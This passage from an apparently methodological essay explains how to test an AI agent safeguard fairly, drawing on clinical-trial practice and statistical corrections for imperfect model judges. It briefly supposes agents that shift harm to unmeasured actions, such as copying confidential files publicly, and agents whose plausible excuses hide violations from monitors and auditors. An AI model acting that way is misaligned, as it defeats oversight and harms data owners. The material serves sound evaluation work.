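Robotics offers a more informative way to keep records. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots on six handling tasks while deliberately causing faults, such as swapping the objects named in an instruction or making one robot arm release an object before the other was ready to take it. For each run, the study recorded whether the fault had taken effect, whether the robot had broken a safety rule, and whether the robot had finished the task. It judged safety by applying fixed rules to the simulator's state, independently of task completion.

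In 82 valid runs, the robot finished its task but broke a safety rule. A benchmark that recorded only task success would have counted all 82 as good results. The separate check on the fault prevents a robot from being credited with handling a hazard it never met. Tian and colleagues planned tests for 74 combinations of task, robot controller and fault, and obtained valid evidence for 63. Without the check on the fault, the other 11 might have passed as safe.

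UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly recommends that people who label agents' runs use labels that go beyond pass and fail, so that they don't confuse a lack of ability with a lack of safety.

For the engineers' experiment, two yes-or-no labels would give four results: finished safely, finished with a violation, unfinished but safe, and unfinished with a violation. An effective safeguard moves runs from "finished with a violation" to "finished safely", while one that just stops the agent from finishing moves them to "unfinished but safe". A single failure rate falls by the same amount in both cases.

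### A fall that counted only if someone saw a doctor

The researchers running STRIDE, an American trial, had to deal with this kind of problem partway through. The trial tested whether specially trained nurses could prevent serious injuries from falls among people aged 70 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 86 medical practices, with 5,451 participants, to the nurses' programme or to a version of usual care. They originally defined a serious injury as one that led to medical attention.

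The nurses were in regular contact with their patients. If a patient mentioned a fall and a bruise, the nurse might suggest seeing a doctor, and the visit would make the bruise count as a serious injury under the definition. The control group had no such nurses, so the programme could increase the number of injuries recorded in its own arm and hide part of its benefit.

Blinding could not prevent this. Neither the telephone interviewers nor the physicians who reviewed each case knew which group a participant was in (Ganz, Siu and colleagues, 2019, *Protocol for serious fall injury adjudication*). But the doctor's visit had taken place, so an honest reviewer would have to count it.

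In a planned check, Esserman, Gill and colleagues (*A case study of ascertainment bias for the primary outcome*, 2021) calculated the share of lesser injuries, such as sprains and bruises that had not required a night in hospital, that had led to medical attention. That share was 1.14 times as high in the nurses' group as in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.30). Chance could explain the difference, but it was in the direction the researchers had feared. The ratio could also exceed 1 if the programme mainly prevented the mildest injuries, since the remaining ones would more often need a doctor.

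Esserman and colleagues then estimated what would happen under each definition. If the programme truly cut the rate of serious injuries by 20% (a hazard ratio of 0.80), the extra visits would make the ratio appear as 0.86 under the original definition, and the trial's power would fall below 80%. A stricter definition kept fractures, dislocated joints and cuts that needed closing, but counted other injuries only if they led to a night in hospital. They estimated that power would stay at nearly 90% under that definition.

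Discarding events normally reduces power, but in STRIDE the estimated loss from having fewer events was smaller than the loss from diluting the effect. The trial adopted the stricter definition partway through, on the advice of a working group set up to help its safety monitoring board. Changing an outcome during a trial can let researchers pick the version they prefer, but the monitoring plan had specified in advance how to assess the bias and revise the definition.

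The trial seems to have had less power than planned. Bhasin, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *A Randomized Trial of a Multifactorial Strategy to Prevent Serious Fall Injuries*, report that about 5% of participants a year had a serious injury, whereas the plan had assumed 14% in the control group. The researchers extended the maximum follow-up from 40 to 44 months to collect more events, but still recorded only 592 first injuries instead of the 844 originally planned. A standard formula that gives 90% power for 844 events gives about 77% for 592. Bhasin and colleagues say the stricter definition may have contributed to the low rate, but so may the requirement to confirm each injury and greater awareness of falls in both groups. Some of these causes would also have lowered the rate under the original definition, so the shortfall does not show that the original definition would have been better.

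The hazard ratio was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.06), so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The 20% reduction the trial was designed to find is at the very bottom of the interval.

Even under the stricter definition, the nurses could still have affected which injuries were counted. The researchers learned of an injury only if the participant mentioned it in an interview, and people who talked regularly with a nurse about falls might remember more of them. Participants in both groups kept a monthly calendar of falls, which should have reduced any difference in recall.

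### Whether a strict definition still measures what matters

A strict definition of failure leaves out harm that people care about. Counting only injuries that lead to a hospital stay misses a sprained wrist, which can leave an 80-year-old dependent on others for a month. Likewise, engineers who count only altered files miss an agent's failed attempts to alter them, which may be the best warning they get.

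But STRIDE's original definition also counted only some harmful falls, those for which people saw a doctor, and the programme itself could change how often they did so. A broad definition is closer to what matters only if the count tracks the harm in the same way in both arms.

Researchers can also report a broad outcome beside the strict one, as STRIDE did. Participants told interviewers about any injury from a fall, whether or not they had seen a doctor. The hazard ratio for these injuries was 0.90, which was statistically significant and close to the 0.92 for serious injuries. Self-reports are open to other biases, so the broad result is not decisive, but the similar ratios give some reassurance that the strict definition had not picked out injuries that the programme was unusually good or bad at preventing.

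A strict definition of failure can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that defining an unsafe output as any that contains the word "hibiscus" would be perfectly precise but have nothing to do with safety. Arms can also share a definition while using different instruments. A company that wants to compare toxic language in English and French needs one definition of toxicity, but separate word lists and readers for each language.

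A strict definition of failure is most misleading when the treatment shifts harm into a category the definition leaves out. Suppose a safeguard stops an agent from deleting protected files, and the agent copies confidential files to a public folder instead. A count of deletions would be accurate in both arms and would show a large improvement. The experimenters would also have to count the copies, even if one arm's logs recorded them less reliably, and say which count they trusted more.

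## Checks to build into an experiment

The engineers testing the safeguard can look for most of these faults with checks built into the experiment. Some checks must be in place before the first run, because the engineers can't later recover data they didn't log. The rest use the saved records. The table lists the checks in the order the engineers would run them, with roughly what each requires for the invented experiment's 2,000 runs.

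| Check | Main cost | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| List every instrument and setting by arm | About a day's work | Established in trials |
| Fix the failure definition | Several days and a small pilot | Established in trials |
| Cross the safeguard with the measuring setup | A second scoring pass, sometimes many more runs | Rare in trials, a proposal for AI |
| Score all runs blind with one frozen pipeline | One scoring pass after the last run | Established for human assessors |
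| Plant known failures | About 400 edited transcripts | A proposal, with a relative in epidemiology |
| Audit recorded failures and other runs | About 160 hours of reading | Some trials do the equivalent |
| Count events the safeguard cannot affect | Little, if chosen in advance | Established in epidemiology, a proposal for AI |
| Ask the judge to guess the arm | One extra question per run | Known but disputed in trials, a proposal for AI |

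### Listing the instruments

The engineers start by listing everything that can affect whether a failure is included in the final count, including the logging program, the monitor and its threshold, the judge's model version and instructions, the time limits, and anyone who can restart a run. Beside each item they write its setting in each arm. The list would show that the safeguard's second program writes log entries in only one arm, but it would miss differences that arise under identical settings, such as longer transcripts.

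This is basic practice in clinical research. *Concealment and Blinding*, a page from the American textbook *Rethinking Clinical Trials*, says that researchers should collect objective outcomes, such as hospital admissions, the same way in both arms even when blinding is impractical. It also warns against questions that refer to the conditions of the trial, such as asking dialysis patients whether their dialysis time influenced how they feel. Asking a judge whether the agent broke a rule "despite the safeguard" would be the same mistake.

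*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* applies this practice to trials that give some people access to AI and others none. Its 33 guidelines include using the same scoring criteria and the same instruments for recording harms in both arms. If researchers have to change a metric partway through, they should report both the original and the revised analysis. The paper also lists "instrumentation" as a threat to validity, meaning that the measuring procedure changes over time or between conditions. Its example is an update to the AI tool that participants use, but that changes the treatment, so an update to the judge halfway through scoring would fit the definition better.

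A setting can also change without the engineers touching it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI access affects human performance. One had seen a publicly available model begin to refuse many more requests after an update, and could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues consider such changes most damaging when they reach participants unevenly, and suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. These examples concern the AI under test, but a judge that runs on another company's servers can change in the same way, so the engineers should record its exact version at the start and end of scoring.

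### Fixing the failure definition

Next, the engineers write down what counts as a failure before they see any outcomes. They might count any forbidden change to a protected file as a failure and report blocked attempts separately. Crashes, timeouts and refusals would count as unfinished runs and stay in the failure rate's denominator. A run whose log is lost would count as missing, not as a success.

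*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing a single main outcome in advance, registering the exclusion rules, and having someone who does not know which arm a run belongs to review possible protocol violations. A pilot of perhaps 50 runs per arm will turn up cases that the definition does not cover. The engineers can settle those cases and leave the pilot runs out of the results.

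Fixing the definition in advance stops anyone from choosing one because it gives the result they want, but the definition may still work differently in the two arms. The STRIDE researchers fixed theirs in advance, yet it depended on whether a patient saw a doctor, which the treatment could change. The engineers should therefore check, for each clause of the definition, whether the safeguard could change how a run is classified without changing the harm.

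### Crossing the safeguard with the measurement

The safeguard may change what the agent does, but its second program also adds entries to the log. A two-by-two design separates these by measuring runs with and without the safeguard in both ways. In the control arm, the second program can run silently, recording its verdict on each command but blocking nothing and telling the agent nothing. In the treatment arm, the engineers can delete its entries from a copy of the log. They then score every run twice. If the safeguard is worthless and the agent fails 100 times in each arm, the counts might be:

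| Recorded failures in 1,000 runs | Without the second program's entries | With the entries |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 69 | 89 |
| Safeguard | 79 | 99 |

The original experiment compared 69 with 99. Each row of the table contains the same runs measured in two ways, so the 20 extra failures must come from the instrument. The engineers could have found this measurement difference without testing a safeguard, by measuring one set of ordinary runs both ways.

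Within each column, the safeguard arm still has 10 more recorded failures. The design removes only the differences that the engineers thought to cross, so it cannot show whether the safeguard causes the extra failures or whether the agent's written reasons help the judge to find them.

Scoring the runs twice takes little extra work. But if the measuring setup could affect the agent, for example by slowing it down, each of the four cells needs its own runs. Testing whether the safeguard's apparent effect depends on the setup then takes about four times as many runs as testing for an overall effect, according to the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

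*Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* describes a precedent, an Estonian trial of hormone therapy in which researchers randomly assigned women to a blind or a non-blind version before the women had joined. Many then chose not to join, and the version seems to have affected who did, so differences between the two versions could reflect who took part rather than the blinding. Agent runs involve no choice about joining, so the design should work better for them, provided the engineers keep the runs that crash.

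### Scoring every run the same way

After the last run, the engineers freeze the judge's version, its instructions, the cut-offs and the program that extracts the verdict. They then score all 2,000 transcripts in random order, so any drift during scoring should affect both arms about equally. If they scored the control arm in March and the treatment arm in May, an update to the judge could look like an effect of the safeguard.

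Before scoring, a program removes the arm labels and replaces file names such as "run_412_safeguard" with random numbers. It also has to remove or replace folder names, timestamps and settings stored at the top of each file. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends similar steps for human graders: removing metadata, shuffling the outputs, and using graders who have no other part in the study. It also recommends measuring how well graders agree and watching for drift. The engineers can check for drift by including 50 transcripts twice, near the start and near the end.

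Blinding in trials takes continual effort. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) examined 52 trials published in leading journals. Assessors were blind in 44 of them, but only 27 of those 44 reports explained how the researchers had kept assessors blind. Common methods were asking patients not to reveal their treatment and replacing assessors who had learned it. Similarly, under the protocol for a trial on diabetic foot ulcers, *Reducing the impact of diabetic foot ulcers (REDUCE)*, an assessor who learns a patient's treatment stops assessing that patient.

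A model judge can assess each transcript in a separate context, so a clue in one need not influence how it judges the next. Putting many transcripts into the same prompt would remove this advantage.

Neither freezing nor blinding changes the text of the transcripts, so the judge can still miss more failures in one arm.

### Planting known failures

Planting the same violations in both arms directly tests whether the monitor and judge find them equally often. The engineers copy runs in which nothing went wrong and insert a forbidden command and its output into each copy. They mix the copies in with the real transcripts before scoring and remove them before counting the real violations.

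Suppose the detection rate for planted failures is 90% in one arm and 80% in the other. The experiment needs about 200 planted failures per arm to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need only about 32 per arm if the rates were 90% and 60%, but almost 700 if they were 90% and 85%.

Planting failures in saved transcripts cannot measure how many failures the log misses. In the invented control arm, the log records 90 of the 100 failures, and the monitor and judge find 60 of those 90. A test that used planted transcripts would therefore estimate sensitivity at 67%, when it is actually 60%. To test the log as well, the engineers would have to plant failures during the run, by having a script carry out forbidden commands on a test system.

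These tests also don't measure false alarms. To measure them, the engineers can plant lookalikes, which are commands that seem dangerous but that the task permits. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3% would take about 770 lookalikes per arm. A judge probably raises false alarms more often on lookalikes than on ordinary commands, so the rate on lookalikes is useful for comparing the arms but not for estimating the rate on ordinary commands.

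Planted failures may not resemble real ones. An engineer may invent a violation cruder than anything the agent would do. In the safeguard arm, someone also has to write the agent's reason for the command, and a plausible excuse will hide a violation better than a frank admission. The command must be one the second program would have let through, since a blocked command does no damage.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar assumption in epidemiology. To test an analysis, researchers sometimes add artificial cases to an outcome that the treatment does not affect, so that they know what effect the analysis should find. This works only if the added cases have the same measurement error as the original ones.

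The engineers can make planted failures more realistic by copying violations from real runs, or by instructing the agent in each arm to break a rule, so that it writes its own reasons. An agent instructed to break a rule may still behave differently from one that breaks it unprompted, so a large gap in detection between arms is stronger evidence than a match. If the judge often misses obvious violations in one arm, it is unlikely to do better there with subtle ones. But it could catch obvious violations equally well in both arms and still miss more of the subtle ones in one of them.

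### Reading runs that nobody flagged

In an audit, a careful reader who does not know which arm each run came from checks the recorded failures and a random sample of the other runs. This uses real failures, but missed ones are scarce. The end-of-study biopsies in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial served a similar purpose. None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for such an audit or for planted failures.

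In the invented experiment, there are only 168 recorded failures, so the engineers can read all of them and discard the 18 false alarms. The remaining runs contain the missed failures:

| | With safeguard | Without safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs not recorded as failures | 901 | 931 |
| Missed failures among them | 10 | 40 |
| Missed failures visible in the log | 10 | 30 |
| Expected finds in 300 runs, from the log alone | 3 | 10 |

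If the engineers can read only the log, they would need to read about 750 runs per arm, which is most of the experiment, for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If they can also compare the protected files before and after each run, they would find the other ten failures and need only about 400 runs per arm. Reading those 800 runs and the 168 recorded failures would take about 160 hours at ten minutes a run.

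Engineers can save time by reading every run that the monitor flagged but the judge cleared. There are likely to be few of these runs. In the invented experiment, they include 5 of the 10 missed failures with the safeguard and 15 of the 40 without it. If the engineers record each run's chance of being selected for reading, they can later use the same labels to adjust the estimated effect.

Agents that write persuasive explanations can mislead human auditors too. If auditors are fooled more often in one arm, the audit will reproduce the bias it was meant to detect.

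### Events the safeguard cannot affect

Another way to compare the instruments is to count something that the safeguard cannot change, which epidemiologists call a *negative-control outcome*. According to Núñez and Matthews, the treatment must have no plausible effect on this outcome, and whatever influences detection of the main outcome must also influence detection of the control. A difference in the control outcome between the arms then suggests a fault in the study.

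Their examples show how easily researchers can choose a poor negative control. One study found more diabetes among people who had started taking statins, perhaps because doctors tested them more. The researchers used peptic ulcers as a negative control. But doctors usually find ulcers when a patient complains of symptoms, whereas they often find diabetes by screening people who feel well. Equal numbers of ulcers would therefore not rule out unequal screening for diabetes.

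Another study examined high blood potassium in people who stopped or continued a drug that raises it, and used bone fractures as the control. A fracture usually sends someone to hospital, while high potassium often shows up only in a routine blood test. Núñez and Matthews suggest that another laboratory value, such as cholesterol, would have been a better control.

For the safeguard, the engineers might count network outages that interrupt the agent's work, using the same logs, monitor and judge. They should count only outages in the first few minutes of a run, because the safeguard may lengthen runs and so expose them to more outages. If outages occur in 200 of 1,000 runs in each arm, and this chain detects 90% of them with the safeguard and 60% without it, the recorded counts will be 180 and 120, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. If outages occurred in only 10 runs per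 arm, the counts would be 9 and 6, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Recognising an outage does not require judgement about permissions, so outages test only part of the chain. If the safeguard checks only commands that change files, reading files outside the task would be a closer control. But an agent that has to write down its reasons may also become more careful about reading files. The more closely the control resembles the failure, the harder it is to be sure that the treatment does not affect it.

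Researchers can also compare the arms on the main outcome during a period when the treatment cannot have worked. Núñez and Matthews describe studies that compared covid-19 infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies had formed. The engineers could switch the safeguard on after the tenth command, without warning the agent, and compare violations between the arms in the first ten commands. If the judge recorded fewer of them in the safeguard arm, the later text would probably be affecting how it read the earlier commands. This check would not detect logging differences that begin only when the safeguard is switched on.

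Random assignment makes negative controls easier to interpret, because a difference between randomised arms cannot be due to confounding. But finding no difference is weak reassurance. Bots and colleagues point out that the control may have too few events, or that two biases may cancel. They advise deciding in advance what will count as no difference. Even if the chain recorded 180 outages in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.83 to 1.21, so the engineers could not rule out a 10% gap.

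Negative controls can also miss errors that are equal in both arms. A chain that detected half of all outages with and without the safeguard would pass. Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls, where researchers know there is an effect, may work better for errors that shrink a result. Planted failures can serve the same purpose. Bots and colleagues also cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the outcome being studied.

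### Asking the judge to guess the arm

The engineers can check whether blinding has worked by asking the judge which arm each transcript came from. They should ask in a separate request after the judge has labelled the run, so that the question cannot affect the label. In the foot ulcer trial, assessors answer this question at every assessment and also give their reasons, which may reveal a clue that someone forgot to remove.

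Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) compare ways to score the answers in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. The Bang index is the share of correct guesses in an arm minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" counted as neither. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 if everyone guesses correctly. In a trial where cardiologists reviewed interpretations by an AI system or by sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, the index was 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers', so the cardiologists could hardly tell them apart.

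Researchers need to compare the guesses across arms. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also discuss, nearly all patients believed they were getting real acupuncture, including all 42 who received it and 19 of the 21 who received the sham. Looking only at the patients who received real acupuncture would suggest that blinding had failed completely.

The test's well-known flaw is that assessors can guess correctly on a hunch. O'Keeffe notes that they may assume patients who recover received the therapy. If the therapy helps, those guesses will tend to be right even though nothing has revealed the treatment.

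*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) shows how outcomes can shape participants' guesses about which treatment they received. The trials tested whether scratching the lining of the womb helps women to conceive, and found no evidence that it does. The researchers randomly assigned 293 women to guess their treatment either soon after the procedure or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant, and analysed the 278 who gave at least one guess. Among the late guessers who conceived, all nine who had the real procedure guessed that they had received it, as did five of the eight who had a sham. Among the late guessers who did not conceive, 29 of the 57 who had the real procedure and 15 of the 62 who had a sham guessed the same.

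The main clue was pain rather than pregnancy. The real procedure had an average pain score of 4.5 out of 10, against 1.4 for the sham. The number of pregnancies was also small, at 17 among the 136 late guessers, and the early and late groups guessed similarly overall.

For rare failures, the flaw matters less. Suppose a judge's guess depends only on whether a run looks like a failure. It guesses "safeguard" with probability a for runs that look like failures and b for the rest. If r is the share of runs that look like failures in each arm, then

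difference in "safeguard" guesses = (a − b) × (r_T − r_C)

If the judge's guesses depend only on whether a run appears to have failed, the rate at which it guesses "safeguard" cannot differ between arms by more than the failure rates do. A safeguard that cut apparent failures from 10% to 5% could therefore create a gap of at most 5 percentage points. If the judge guesses "safeguard" for 80% of runs in one arm and 40% in the other, it must be using other clues. The engineers can also compare guesses only among runs without a recorded failure, although the judge could still identify the arm if the safeguard makes the agent visibly more careful.

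Trials seldom use the test, and *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most do not measure the quality of blinding at all. The reporting guideline CONSORT no longer recommends the test. Lensen and colleagues explain that knowing the treatment matters only if it changes something, and they found no evidence that it had affected the behaviours they measured. A judge may likewise recognise an arm and still score its transcripts fairly. The engineers can check this by having the judge score the same transcripts with true and false arm labels attached. If the false labels change the verdicts, the judge's beliefs about the arm are influencing its scoring.

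### Treatments that show in the output

Many treatments are impossible to hide from participants. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that participants in AI trials usually cannot be blind, because using the AI is an obvious part of the task. Blinding the assessors or analysts helps only partly, since participants' expectations may already have changed their work. Whether to include the effect of those expectations depends on the research question. A company that wants to know how its staff will perform with AI may want to include it, whereas someone measuring the model's capabilities would not.

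*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that assessors can still be blinded when participants cannot. Blinding them is harder in the safeguard experiment, because the agent's written reasons reveal the arm but are also evidence. Removing those reasons might hide the agent's admission that it knew a command was forbidden. Having another model rewrite every transcript in a neutral style could also lose evidence, perhaps more in one arm than in the other.

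Some trials have dealt with this by dividing up the work. In one that O'Keeffe found, a separate researcher who knew the treatments took the single measure that would have revealed them to the blind assessors. Two others could record assessments, remove the revealing parts and have a new assessor rate the edited recordings. Similarly, a program could check whether protected files changed, a blind judge could read the agent's commands without its reasons, and another judge could read the full transcript to decide whether the agent had concealed anything. If the full and shortened transcripts give different results, the engineers will need the audit to find out which is more accurate.

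They could also give the control arm a sham safeguard that asks for reasons and runs the second program but lets every command through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a similar control for trials with people, a placeholder interface with the AI features switched off. A sham would make the transcripts more alike, but if writing down a reason is enough to prevent failures, the sham will prevent them too, and the comparison will measure only the benefit of blocking commands. Adding a third arm with no safeguard would let them measure the full effect, but it would require another 1,000 runs and bring back the original measurement problem.

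### Why blinding the analysts is not enough

Even an analyst who does not know which arm is which can influence the result. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (Fisher, 2020) studies a related precaution in observational research, which is to choose the methods before seeing the outcomes. Analysts who can predict the outcomes from other information can still choose a method that favours the answer they want.

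Fisher modelled an analyst who deliberately does this. An analyst who cannot see the outcomes can exaggerate the result, on average, at least half as much as one who can see them. This holds under certain assumptions, when the available information explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes and the treatment has no effect.

Writing the rule for handling timeouts before the first run would prevent a bias that can remain even when the arms' labels are hidden. An engineer who sees the arms only as "A" and "B" might notice that A has far more timeouts. Knowing that the safeguard slows the agent down, the engineer could infer that A has the safeguard and choose a rule that makes it look good.

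## Correcting a comparison after the fact

Engineers who know how often their monitor and judge err in each arm can correct a distorted comparison by using those error rates to estimate what an accurate count would have been. The corrected result has a wider margin of error.

### Working back from the recorded rate

The recorded-rate formula predicts the count from the true failure rate and the chain's errors. Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

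estimated true rate = (recorded rate − false-positive rate) ÷ J

In case A, where the safeguard did not reduce failures, the chain recorded failures in 9% of control runs and 6% of treatment runs. It raised no false alarms, so J equals the sensitivity.

| | Control | Treatment | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 9% | 6% | Down by a third |
| Corrected with each arm's own sensitivity (90%, 60%) | 10% | 10% | None |
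| Corrected with one pooled sensitivity (75%) | 12% | 8% | Down by a third |

The pooled correction fails because it divides both recorded rates by the same number, so the ratio between the arms stays the same and the false gap grows from 3 to 4 percentage points.

Using a separate sensitivity for each arm removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. If the engineers audited 200 random runs in each arm, containing about 20 true failures per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference would extend roughly 5 points either side of zero. The interval for the uncorrected difference extends only 2.3 points either side of its centre, but it is centred on a spurious reduction.

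Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimate for model judges. They show that with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity and a recorded rate of 30%, about 200 careful labels bring the interval's total width below 10 percentage points. They also show that the estimate stays unbiased when the labelled cases contain a different share of failures from the runs under study, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on the true outcome. When failures are rare, engineers can therefore measure sensitivity on a set with many failures, including planted ones. But a safeguard that changes the text can easily make the verdict depend on more than the true outcome, so this result may not justify using one set of labels for both arms.

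### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the judge's average without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many machine predictions with a few accurate labels and still get valid confidence intervals, whatever model made the predictions.

To use it in case A, the engineers start with the judge's failure rate over all 1,000 control runs, 9%. A careful reader then labels 200 of those runs at random and finds 20 failures, of which the judge had caught 18. The judge missed 2 failures in 200 runs, so the engineers add 1 point to its rate and get 10%. In the treatment arm the reader also finds 20 failures, but the judge had caught only 12. It missed 8, so they add 4 points to its 6% rate and again get 10%. The corrected rates would rarely match this exactly in a real audit,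 but the corrections are right on average.

With these numbers, the interval for the difference extends about 3.8 points either side of zero. With the careful labels alone, it would extend 5.9 points, so the judge's labels are useful despite their bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples.

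The engineers must calculate the correction separately in each arm. Pooling the two audits would add 2.5 points to both rates, giving 11.5% and 8.5% and leaving the false gap at 3 points. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) derives a general formula for this bias. It equals the difference between the judge's average errors in the two arms, so labelling more runs does not reduce it. Mozer also shows that the basic method is identical to one that survey statisticians described in 1976. Survey statisticians routinely correct subgroups separately, but Mozer found advice to do so largely missing from the newer literature.

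The audit also has to include runs that the judge passed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to identify remote jobs among LinkedIn postings and then estimated how much more they paid. A check of the postings labelled remote found no problem. But the model had missed better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. A blind audit of both groups, those labelled remote and those not, corrected the estimate.

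### What happens when the judge is poor

The Rogan–Gladen estimate divides by J, so it becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If J is 0.1, a 1-point error in the recorded rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate. Prediction-powered inference adds a correction instead of dividing by J, so it does not magnify errors in this way.

A refined version, *PPI++* (2023), also adjusts how much the judge counts:

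estimate = failure rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on the audited runs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The refined version chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. If the judge's labels carry little information, λ is therefore close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the careful labels. The original method fixes λ at 1, so its intervals can be wider than those from the careful labels alone.

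Neither version works well when failures are very rare. Suppose the judge misses a failure in 0.1% of runs. An audit of 200 random runs would contain no missed failures about four times in five, and the correction would then be zero. If the audit contained one, the correction would be 0.5 percentage points, five times the true rate.

### Reusing labels from one arm

Careful labels are expensive, and a company often has them for its existing system but not for the new one, so it might correct both systems' scores with the old system's error rates. Li proved that this removes the shrinkage caused by an imperfect judge but enlarges the part of the difference due to unequal measurement, dividing it by the old system's J. In case A, applying the control arm's 90% sensitivity to both arms increases the false reduction from 3 points to 3.3. If the control arm's J were 0.3, a false reduction of 3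 points would become 10.

Li tested this on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using software tests to determine the true outcomes. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of that increase comes from dividing sampling noise by J rather than from unequal measurement.

Labelling both versions is safer, but then the judge may save little work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's intervals by only 5%, about as much as nine more labelled tasks would. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ. The judge helps there only if it tends to make the same mistakes about both versions.

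### Fiedler's comparison of two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the most detailed demonstration of the effects reused labels can have. It is about grading exam answers for accuracy and is not a safety experiment, but the same arithmetic applies. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler knew the true results from the answer key.

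Fiedler used a third of the questions as the labelled set and tested the corrections on the rest. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one without labels. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, so +0.048 means Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
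|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.115 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −0.330 | −0.218 | −0.089 | −0.057 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.002 | −0.066 | −0.037 | −0.008 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.137 | −0.009 | −0.008 |
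| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 | +0.133 | −0.007 | −0.004 |

In biology, both judges favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. All four confidence intervals excluded zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It also accepted 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers, so its J on Qwen was 0.38. It accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers overall. With the Qwen rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates Gemma 3's accuracy as (69.9 − 60.5) ÷ 0.38, or about 25%, when its true accuracy was 76.6%.

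Separate labels helped, but no method did well in biology. The Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful, running from −0.635 to +0.528 with Mistral Large. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true difference. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals but did not make the estimates much more accurate. With judges this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, which were the same for both judges. An unrepresentative set of questions could therefore explain why the two estimates were wrong by similar amounts.

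In maths the models were almost tied, but the raw scores and the shared correction still put Qwen ahead with both judges, and their intervals again excluded zero. With separate labels, every interval included the true difference, and the PPI++ intervals were narrower than the Rogan–Gladen ones.

The size of these errors may not carry over to safety experiments. The judges were asked to assess the reasoning, but the answer key records only the final choice, so a judge that rejected poor reasoning behind a correct answer was marked wrong. That may have lowered J. Also, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, whereas many safety failures are rare. The result does show that a standard correction can make a misleading comparison worse while still producing a confident answer.

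### Equal J does not mean equal errors

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the gap between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. A large gap is a good reason not to share labels, but a small one is weak reassurance. In the maths results, for example, the intervals for that gap included zero with both judges.

If a judge is quicker to call something a failure in one arm, it gains sensitivity there but loses specificity, so J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) may hardly change. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analyses data from a programme of extra care for high-risk patients, in which high medical costs stood in for medical need. The false-positive rate was 64% and the false-negative rate 13% among enrolled patients, compared with 37% and 39% among the rest, yet J was almost the same in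 both groups (0.23 and 0.24). Enrolled patients probably had higher costs partly because staff supervised them more closely.

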